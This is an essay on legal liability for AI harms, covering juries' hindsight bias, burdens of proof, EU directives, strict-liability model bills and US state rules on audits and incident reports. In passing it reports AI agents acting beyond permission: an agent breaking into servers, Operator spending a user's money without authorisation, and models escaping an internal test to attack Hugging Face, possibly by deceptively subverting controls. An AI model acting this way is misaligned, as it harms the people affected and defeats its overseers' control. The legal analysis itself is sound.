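The case concerned a city that had built a drawbridge. Paying an operator to watch it all winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent a possible $1 million flood, so the precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent a year. One group heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Two other groups heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have hired the operator.

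Only 24 percent of the planning group would have hired the operator, but 57 percent of the jurors who knew about the flood found the city negligent for not doing so.

The sample was small, and the participants were students who decided alone. They also received no instruction about the plaintiff's burden of proof, and such an instruction might have led some of them to side with the city. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame, so hindsight might not account for the whole gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that a real defendant would face the same change of setting.

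Jurors can sensibly raise their estimate of a risk somewhat after an accident, because the accident is evidence about the risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome is useful as evidence. Suppose a juror starts out thinking that Halden's agent is equally likely to break in once in 100,000 tasks or once in two million. If it breaks in during its first 100,000 tasks, the juror should become about 93 percent confident in the higher rate. But breach depends on what Halden should have known before release, when the break-in had not yet happened. The juror can properly use the break-in to estimate the true rate, but not to assume that Halden's staff should have known that rate.

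Hindsight may be a particular problem for frontier AI. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports an experiment in which almost 500 jury-eligible citizens made the largest errors in applying negligence when an accident was unlikely but very costly. Most of the catastrophes in the AI statutes fit that description.

### Companies that put a price on safety

Judge Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a company that makes this comparison honestly should look careful. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that mock jurors often see such a company as careless.

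The 489 participants read about a car maker that had decided against a safer electrical design. The new design would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. A court had already awarded compensation of $800,000 over a death, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. Each of them saw only one version of the company's decision, according to the summary in Viscusi (2015), *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*:

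- When the company had made no calculation, 85 percent favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million.
- When it had valued each life at $800,000, about as many favoured punitive damages, but the median rose to $3.5 million.
- When it had used the government's own figure of $3 million, the median rose to $10 million, again with no fall in the share who favoured an award.

The company that valued lives most highly therefore paid the most. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated its figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

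MacCoun points out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that every participant knew about the accident, so hindsight cannot explain the differences between the versions, although the result is often linked to it. Jurors may think it is wrong for a company to trade lives against money. If so, telling them to ignore the outcome would not change their verdict.

The experiment gives developers less reason to avoid calculating costs against risks than it first appears to. Most participants wanted to punish the company that had made no such calculation, so not calculating reduced the award but did not prevent one. Participants also read only a short description, and no defence lawyer explained why engineers compare costs with risks.

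Real juries have reacted in a similar way. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. An internal memo from 1973 had valued a life at $200,000, which made preventing such fires worth only $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. Viscusi calculates that with a realistic value for a life, the change would have been worth about $77 per car. The jurors were angry that the company had used numbers at all, but they could also have found it careless by correcting the value it placed on a life.

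Suppose Halden's engineers wrote a memo correctly concluding that a login block would cost more than the damage it would prevent. The memo would be the company's best evidence of reasonable care, but Orrin's lawyers could present it as a decision to let strangers be hacked. Jurors might be less angry than in the car cases because Orrin lost hardware rather than lives, but a developer defending a similar memo after a mass-casualty attack could not expect the same leniency.

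### What judges, instructions and deliberation can correct

*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) compared 277 mock jurors with 95 state judges. In the test case, regulators had ordered a railway to stop running trains until it improved a section of track. Some participants decided before any accident whether to keep the order in force, and others decided after a spill whether the railway had been reckless enough to owe punitive damages. Among mock jurors, 33 percent of those who decided before the accident ruled against the railway, compared with 67 percent of those who decided after it. Among judges, the figures were 15 and 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

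The mock jurors also paid surprisingly little attention to the size of the loss. They ruled against the railway 68 percent of the time when the spill did $24 million of damage and 66 percent when it did $240,000, although the repair would have cost $2.3 million. (Some may have reasoned that a repaired track would prevent several accidents.)

Hindsight affected judges too. Those who knew about the spill estimated the probability of an accident to be almost twice as high as those who did not. Judges may have ruled for the railway more often mainly because they understood that the law requires much more than carelessness for punitive damages. If so, judges would improve decisions about recklessness more than decisions about negligence, which depend on estimates of risk.

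Exxon helped fund the research behind this comparison, and Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* attacked the case against juries that Hastie and Viscusi built on it. According to MacCoun, Lempert argues that judges and jurors show about the same bias after allowing for differences in how the researchers tested them. MacCoun adds that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

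These experiments also compare judges with individual jurors, but real jurors deliberate. Groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, so a jury might do as well as a judge. However, deliberation seems to make decisions about punitive damages worse. In mock-jury experiments collected in *Punitive Damages* (2002), by Sunstein, Hastie and others, group discussion made awards larger and less predictable. Vidmar has criticised the reform proposals that accompany those experiments.

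Ordinary jury instructions have worked poorly. In the drawbridge trial, the judge warned one group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. Fifty-six percent of that group still found the city negligent, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no warning. In another experiment, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors could not or would not follow model instructions for setting punitive damages.

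Stronger methods might reduce hindsight bias more. Researchers have reduced it by making people write down why things could have gone differently, and Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that a verdict form could require this. A court could also split the trial so that jurors assess the precaution before they hear about the damage. Jurors would still guess that something had gone wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial.

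Judges can correct the largest awards after trial. The judge in the Malibu case cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court later threw out a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over a minivan's door latch. A mistake about the level of fault is harder to detect, because jurors who return a general verdict do not explain how they classified the defendant's conduct.

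Some claims under the AI statutes may never reach a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges decide civil-penalty cases under the state's main consumer-protection laws. If courts treat SB 53 the same way, a judge would decide whether a false safety statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and would have to give reasons that a higher court could review. Orrin's negligence claim would still go to a jury if either side asked for one.

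## Rules that ease, shift or remove the burden of proving fault

Orrin would depend less on Halden's records and the jurors' skill if it had to prove less. Judges sometimes let jurors infer carelessness from an accident alone. Legislatures can go further and make a developer prove that it was careful, or make it pay even if it was. These rules help victims whose claims would otherwise fail, but they also make some careful developers pay.

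### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a negligence rule that lets courts treat some accidents as evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's warehouse window onto a man in the street. The man could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, but barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. The English judges held that the accident itself was enough evidence of negligence unless the dealer could show otherwise.

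Many American courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this question is of little use for AI because it does not separate careful developers from careless ones. Halden, for example, controls its servers whether or not it tested its agent. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, the test is instead whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

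That is a better question, but hard to answer for a new technology. Suppose carelessness raises a developer's chance of a serious break-in from 1 percent to 5 percent. If one developer in five is careless, careless developers cause about 56 percent of the break-ins. If only one in ten is careless, they cause about 36 percent, and a break-in is more likely to have come from a careful developer. Jurors know from ordinary life how people handle barrels, but not how AI agents behave. Orrin might therefore have to pay an expert to explain how often agents break in despite good precautions, an expense the doctrine could otherwise save.

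Under res ipsa loquitur, Orrin must still prove its loss and connect the break-in to Halden's agent. Halden can respond with evidence of its precautions or of another cause. In most states, jurors may infer negligence but do not have to. In California, jurors must find Halden negligent if it offers no evidence of care, but they may decide either way once it offers some.

### The malfunction doctrine

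Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule for AI. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim would reach the jury without an expert or any other evidence of breach. The article suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- Its behaviour violated a clear expectation of safety.
- It did something its developer specifically intended it not to do, or would have been careless not to forbid.

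Orrin's break-in would probably meet all three definitions. If the agent had only crashed the site by sending too many price requests, its conduct might have met none of them. Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction for medical chatbots, which malfunction if they invent plainly false information but not if they suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

The comparison with crime is complicated because most crimes require a state of mind. A human intruder is guilty only if he knew or intended certain things, and a court would have to decide what the equivalent is for an AI agent. Rhode Island's S0358, a bill pending in June 2025, would have presumed that the AI had whatever mental state the tort required. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the developer would have been liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would have been negligent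 or intentional in a human. A developer could therefore have been liable even after taking considerable care. The malfunction doctrine uses much the same comparison, but only to get the victim's case to a jury.

A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness if a careful developer could have prevented it. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction usually means that the developer either missed a serious risk it should have detected or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Haykel (2025) gives a counterexample in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to prevent such purchases. A person who did the same might have committed a crime. But the purchase alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was careless, because even a very rare failure will eventually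 happen to somebody as more people use an agent.

The doctrine is still useful because negligence covers accidents that product liability usually does not. Product liability generally applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so it would not cover a model that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face, or a model stolen from a developer's servers.

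However, the doctrine helps only with breach. If Halden's agent had copied Orrin's files without damaging anything, many courts would still have dismissed the claim as one for pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan also proposes expanding developers' duty to include taking care not to release agents that do what criminal law and the intentional torts forbid. A victim in Hugging Face's position would probably need courts to adopt both proposals.

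### A permitted inference or a reversed burden

The malfunction doctrine has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the malfunction satisfies only Orrin's burden of production, so Orrin reaches the jury on breach but must still convince it. In the stronger form, Halden has the burden of persuasion and must show that it was more likely than not careful.

The two forms differ most when records are missing. Suppose nobody can show why Halden released its agent without a login block, and each juror thinks the decision was as likely careless as not. Halden wins under the permitted inference, and Orrin wins under the reversed burden.

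A permitted inference can lead to inconsistent verdicts, because two juries can hear the same evidence and disagree about whether to infer fault. Hindsight makes jurors more inclined to infer it. A reversed burden produces more consistent results when evidence is missing, but it is hard on a careful company that kept poor records. It could also be hard on a company with good records, since experts disagree about how much testing is enough and Halden would lose under this rule if the jury could not decide.

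On the other hand, a reversed burden makes it riskier for a developer to avoid testing. A missing test report deprives Orrin of evidence under ordinary negligence, but it would deprive Halden if Halden had to prove its own care.

Legislators who reverse the burden of proving breach should also say who must prove that the breach caused the harm. If jurors find Halden negligent only because it failed to prove that it was careful, nobody has identified a particular careless act, so Orrin cannot show that such an act led to the break-in. The plaintiff in *Byrne v. Boadle* avoided this problem because the accident suggested both that someone had been careless and that the carelessness made the barrel fall. If a statute shifted only the burden on breach, Halden might still win the case because Orrin could not prove causation.

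### European presumptions

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives to help victims of AI systems get evidence and prove their claims. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have applied to claims that require fault. Article 3 would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about a "high-risk" AI system once a claimant had shown that the claim was plausible and had made reasonable attempts to get the evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

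Article 4 would have eased proof of causation. The claimant would have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage and that the defendant had breached a legal duty meant to prevent such damage (unless the court had already presumed the breach). The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the output if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have done so only if the connection was also excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption under either article.

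Article 4 might have helped Orrin, but Article 3 would not have applied if Halden's price-collecting agent did not count as high-risk. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He recommended truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should never cause harm, such as autonomous vehicles, and rebuttable presumptions for most others. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

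The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault. The claimant must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the defendant, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect if any of these is true:

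- The defendant failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage while someone was using the product in a reasonably foreseeable way.

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. Article 10 also covers cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

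The rule for complex cases could be very useful to claimants suing AI developers, but "excessively difficult" is a vague test, and courts in different countries may apply it differently. Nearly every claim about a neural network is technically complex. A lenient court might apply the presumption to almost all of them, while a strict one might decide that the claimant could prove the case with a good expert and the developer's test reports.

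Developers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may exclude this defence. For a hosted model that the developer can still update, that time extends for as long as the developer controls the model. Hacker argued that the contrast between fault in one Commission proposal and strict liability in the other was fictional. The defence gives some support to that criticism, because the parties must argue about what the developer could have known, as they would under a fault rule.

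Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. A recent correction settled that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. Because a directive binds governments rather than private companies, a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national law for a while. Northern Ireland must also implement the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

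Orrin could not have used this directive even if it were a European company, because only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot recover for property used exclusively for work. If Halden's agent wiped a family's photographs from a home computer, the family could rely on every presumption above.

### Easier proof of causation

American judges have developed their own ways to help victims prove causation. In *Zuchowicz*, a navy hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Calabresi allowed an inference from the breach to causation, which the defendant could have rebutted with evidence that a normal dose would also have caused the disease.

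Calabresi's rule matters most when carelessness increased a risk without doubling it. If careful developers have a 1 percent chance of a break-in and careless ones have a 5 percent chance, carelessness accounts for four in five of the careless developers' break-ins. A victim could meet the ordinary civil standard with those figures alone. If careful developers instead have a 4 percent chance, carelessness accounts for only one in five. Calabresi's rule might still let the victim recover full damages, even though the break-in would probably have happened anyway.

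Some courts avoid this result in medical cases by awarding a share of the damages. A patient whose doctor's mistake reduced the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points may receive about 20 percent of full compensation. A similar rule for AI would reduce the number of developers that pay for harm they did not cause, but it would require much better risk estimates than anyone has now.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be a closer precedent for a skipped safety test. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a warning sign, and California law required one or the other. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have witnessed the accident as well as attempted a rescue. A safety test or monitoring system would also have provided evidence, so Orrin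 could argue that Halden should not benefit from the lack of evidence it created.

These cases help a victim who knows which company was careless. It is much harder to excuse a victim from proving whose model did the damage. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had been exposed to a harmful drug before birth could not identify the manufacturer, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from each maker according to its share of the market. That was reasonably fair because the companies used the same formula. AI models differ in their skills and safeguards, so a developer's market share is weak evidence of whether its model carried out a particular attack.

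### Strict liability

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for both because it treats them as abnormally dangerous.

Under the third *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing resources, but accepts that courts would probably disagree about the level of risk. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the argument that the activity is uncommon. Courts have also generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them, and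 gun makers have avoided it on this ground.

A legislature could settle both issues by statute. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). It declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous and makes their developers liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". It would cover models that escape during internal tests as well as those a company sells.

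The victim must still prove that a frontier model caused "catastrophic harm", which means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over twelve months. Property damage over twelve months also counts.

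Orrin's loss would be far too small to qualify under the bill unless Halden's agent had damaged hundreds of other companies in the same year. Someone would have to find those companies and prove what happened at each. Similarly, if a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, the family might need to prove that the developer's models had caused 99 other deaths within a year, which could be harder than proving that the company had been careless towards one teenager. The bill would work much better for a single cyberattack or biological attack, where the scale of the harm would be obvious.

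The model must also be powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe, and the developer must have carried out a training run above a set size, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. If the developer disputed the size of the run, a victim would probably need the developer's own records to prove it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes in the five years after release. Foreseeability is usually a test for negligence, so a victim would again need test results or published research showing what the developer could have expected. But the victim would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Publishing weights that others can retrain also makes many kinds of misuse foreseeable.

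The institute's other model bill, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), has no catastrophe threshold and lets companies sue, so it would be more useful to Orrin. It designates frontier models as products, but the victim must still prove a defect. A court would consider whether people could intervene in time to prevent the harm, whether the developer had "reasonable safety and security protocols", and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. These questions are close to those in a negligence case, so Orrin would need much of the same evidence from Halden.

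The product bill shifts the burden of proof to the developer on one important issue. A developer that blames someone else's changes to its model must prove that the changes were substantial and caused the harm. Ordinary retraining does not count, nor do changes the developer should have known its release would make possible.

### Objections to strict liability

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would discourage developers from offering useful services whose benefits go mostly to other people. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer must also decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it has to pay whenever someone misuses an answer, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

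Much of this objection does not apply to the Future of Life Institute's bill, because its catastrophe threshold excludes harms such as a stolen wallet or a single overdose. But the bill also adds up harm over twelve months, so part of the objection still applies. Suppose hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and in one year it saves 5,000 lives and causes 120 deaths through reasonable mistakes. The developer would be liable for the 120 deaths and would receive nothing for the lives saved. Limiting the bill to single events would fix this, but it would also exclude a badly designed chatbot that killed people one at a time.

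Deciding which capabilities are abnormally dangerous is also difficult. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but Ramakrishnan asks how a court should treat one that merely finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Defenders also need to find such flaws. He argues that judges could draw these lines only by weighing risks against benefits, as they do in negligence cases. The institute's bill avoids most of these disputes by relying mainly on the size of the harm. This makes the boundary clearer but more arbitrary, since victims' families would have to prove fault after an incident with 99 victims but not after one with 100.

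The risk of insolvency may weaken incentives more under strict liability than under negligence, although economists dispute this. Ramakrishnan points out that a reversed burden preserves some of negligence's advantage, since the developer can still avoid liability by proving it was careful. To address the insolvency problem, Weil proposes making developers pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) describes this as letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

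Suppose Halden's release has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident, which Halden could afford, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which it could not. The disaster adds $10 million to the expected harm. If courts added $100 million in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the 10 percent chance of paying them would add the same $10 million to Halden's expected liability. This works only if the same precautions prevent both accidents. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the two sides' experts might differ by a factor of a thousand.

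Any increase in liability could also encourage a developer already facing ruin to take more risks. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused a huge loss but has not yet gone to trial. Because it has little left to lose, it might rush out a more dangerous model to try to earn enough to survive.

The objection that fault trials bring public scrutiny that would be lost is probably the easiest to answer, because the Future of Life Institute's bill still allows negligence claims. Many victims would bring a negligence claim alongside one under the bill, hoping to win punitive damages. Scrutiny would decrease most in cases that settled early because the developer's liability was already clear.

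Others object to special AI rules of any kind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general judge-made law can already deal with new technology, while special statutes tend to become outdated and favour established companies. The training threshold of 10²⁶ operations illustrates how a statute can become outdated, because later developers may build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Dickinson's argument is weaker against the malfunction doctrine, which judges could adopt gradually and without naming any technology.

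### Shields for certified developers

Other proposals reduce liability for developers that meet an approved standard. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have protected developers that complied with standards set by third parties. Haykel calls such protection a "carrot" because developers receive it in return for measures like outside audits and public disclosure. In theory, the protection would also make companies more willing to look for dangers, since a worrying test result would be less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

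A shield changes the order of proof. Halden would first show that it held a valid certificate, and Orrin would then have to defeat it. A well-drafted statute would let Orrin do so by proving any of the following:

- Halden withheld a relevant test result from the certifier.
- It stopped following the practices the certifier had approved.
- The agent that attacked Orrin was a later version with materially different behaviour.
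- The certificate did not cover break-ins.

These questions are narrower than whether Halden took reasonable care, and Orrin could answer most of them by comparing the certification file with Halden's records. But Orrin would still need discovery to get those records, so the statute should not let a judge dismiss the case as soon as Halden produces its certificate. If the developer lost the shield only when it was reckless, as under Illinois SB 3444, Orrin would again have to prove what Halden's managers knew.

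The main risk is that a shield protects developers even when the standard is poor. A certifier might approve an agent that nobody had tested against login pages, and Orrin would then lose even if a careful developer would have run the test. Certifiers that compete for developers' business also have a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of companies that produce paperwork instead of safety improvements. Hacker, who supports safe harbours, would define them with numbers where possible. A numerical limit on break-ins would be easy to check, but developers could train their models to pass that particular test.

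A less drastic version would presume that a certified developer had been careful but let the victim prove otherwise. Orrin would then be little worse off than under ordinary negligence, because it has to prove carelessness there too.

Haykel also discusses a compensation fund that would pay victims without asking who was at fault. Such a fund can ease proof of causation too. The American fund for vaccine injuries uses a table of injuries and time limits, and if a listed injury appears within its time limit, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. A similar table for AI would be hard to write while new kinds of accident keep appearing. A fund would also give developers little reason to be careful unless the riskier ones had to contribute more.

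### Four rules applied to one accident

Suppose logs prove that Halden's agent broke into Orrin's servers, and nobody disputes the $4 million loss. Halden ran some tests but has lost the record of why it released the agent without a login block. The remaining evidence does not show whether that decision was careless.

Under ordinary negligence, Halden wins, perhaps at summary judgment. Under a permitted inference, the judge lets the case go to the jury because the break-in would be a crime if a person did it. Jurors can find for Orrin, but if they think both sides' arguments are equally strong, they must find for Halden. Under a reversed burden, Orrin would win if the arguments were equally strong. Halden could avoid losing by finding the record, if the record showed a careful decision. Under a general strict liability rule with no catastrophe threshold, Orrin would win whatever the record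 showed.

The rules' errors are easier to see across a hundred accidents like this one. Suppose careless developers caused 60 of them and careful developers caused 40. Victims have strong evidence against 20 of the careless developers and no useful evidence against the other 40. Of the careful developers, 26 can prove that they were careful and 14 cannot. Assume that when the evidence is unclear and jurors are allowed to infer carelessness, they do so half the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

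| Rule | Victims who win | Careless developers that escape | Careful developers that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Permitted inference | 47 | 20 | 7 |
| Reversed burden | 74 | 0 | 14 |
| Strict liability | 100 | 0 | 40 |

The figures assume that every victim can trace the attack. If only half could, about half as many would win under each rule, because none of the four rules helps a victim who does not know whose agent was responsible.

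Compared with a permitted inference, the reversed burden compensates 27 more victims, 20 of whom were harmed by careless developers. Strict liability compensates another 26, but all of their claims are against developers that could have proved they were careful. Supporters of strict liability would not count these payments as mistakes, because they think a developer should pay for the harm its models cause even when it has done nothing wrong. In this example, a legislature that wanted only careless developers to pay would have no reason to choose strict liability over the reversed burden.

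## Rules that require developers to create and keep evidence

Halden lost the record of why it released its agent without a login block. A reversed burden of proof would decide which side loses when the record is missing, but nobody would learn what happened. Legislators can also require developers to create such records before anyone is hurt, and to keep them.

California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to create and keep evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on a duty to publish and implement a safety framework. The three states differ more on who checks compliance. In July 2026, Illinois' SB 315 became the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

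| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Mainly the attorney general |

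New York may expand developers' duties, because it has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Operating logs

The EU AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems must build them to record events automatically, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and keep technical documentation for ten years. Logs mainly help prove causation. They can also help prove constructive knowledge if they contain a pattern that a careful company would have noticed.

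These duties have little enforcement history. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year. They probably would not cover Halden's price-collecting agent. As the developer of a general-purpose model, Halden would have to document how it trained and tested the model and give EU officials that documentation on request, but it would not have to keep its customers' logs.

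A company could nominally comply by keeping a log that records when a system started and stopped but omits the commands it sent. Often nobody outside the company would notice before a sale, because the EU relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that a product conforms, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center points out. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Victims have three years to sue under the new Product Liability Directive, so a developer could lawfully delete the logs before a victim's lawyer asked for them.

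The directive's preamble gives the lack of legally required logging as an example of a breach that leads a court to presume a product is defective. This example covers products that never had the means to keep a log, but probably not logs that somebody later deleted.

### Frameworks and incident reports

Changes to a published framework, like the framework itself, can help prove breach. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Halden dropped its two-week intrusion test, Orrin would have Halden's dated explanation for the change.

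The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that this model could not.

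Incident reports help to prove knowledge, since a developer that has reported a danger cannot later deny knowing about it. This helps later victims more than the first one. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one occurred. Illinois can therefore prove that a report was late by showing which facts staff had, without proving that anyone concluded an incident had occurred.

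Few accidents qualify as incidents. In both states, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so Orrin's ruined servers would not count. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified either. It injured nobody, so it would count only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, outside a test meant to elicit deception, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), defines incidents more usefully. Its definition includes the first time a model reaches a danger threshold in the developer's own framework, which would create a record before any harm.

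Even a reportable incident may produce little evidence, because the Illinois law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could appear to comply while leaving out the worst part. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise told federal regulators that one of its cars had hit a pedestrian but omitted that the car had then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators could expose the omission because there was video of the crash, but an AI developer may have the only copy of the equivalent evidence.

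### Outside audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and sign the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a similar yearly audit in the December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, but the final law has none.

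This kind of audit is good evidence that a developer broke its own rules but weaker evidence that it was careless, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was adequate. If Halden never promised to test its agent against login pages, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

No Illinois audit has happened yet, but outside assessments can miss serious problems, as one did at Facebook. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The assessor, PwC, told the FTC that the company's controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their permission.

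Independent auditors may be as hard to find as independent expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading outside evaluators and may still own shares in those developers. The Illinois law partly addresses this by requiring the audit report to disclose each auditor's conflicts of interest.

At the federal level, auditing is still voluntary. To implement the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan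 (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A company could therefore keep its December promise by signing a contract with an auditor. None of the five commitments mentions keeping or publishing what the auditor finds. If a company didn't hire an auditor, the FTC might treat the broken public promise as deceptive, and a victim could offer it as evidence of carelessness. But an auditor's draft findings, if the auditor wrote any, would probably help a victim more than the broken promise would.

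### Signatures and staff warnings

An officer's signature helps to prove actual knowledge or recklessness because it identifies a person who had a duty to learn the facts. Neither California nor Illinois requires an officer to sign the framework or the report that accompanies a new model. Ball's draft comes closer, because it would require a framework that names an accountable executive, separates the people who evaluate models from those who sell them, and sets out how warnings reach senior leaders.

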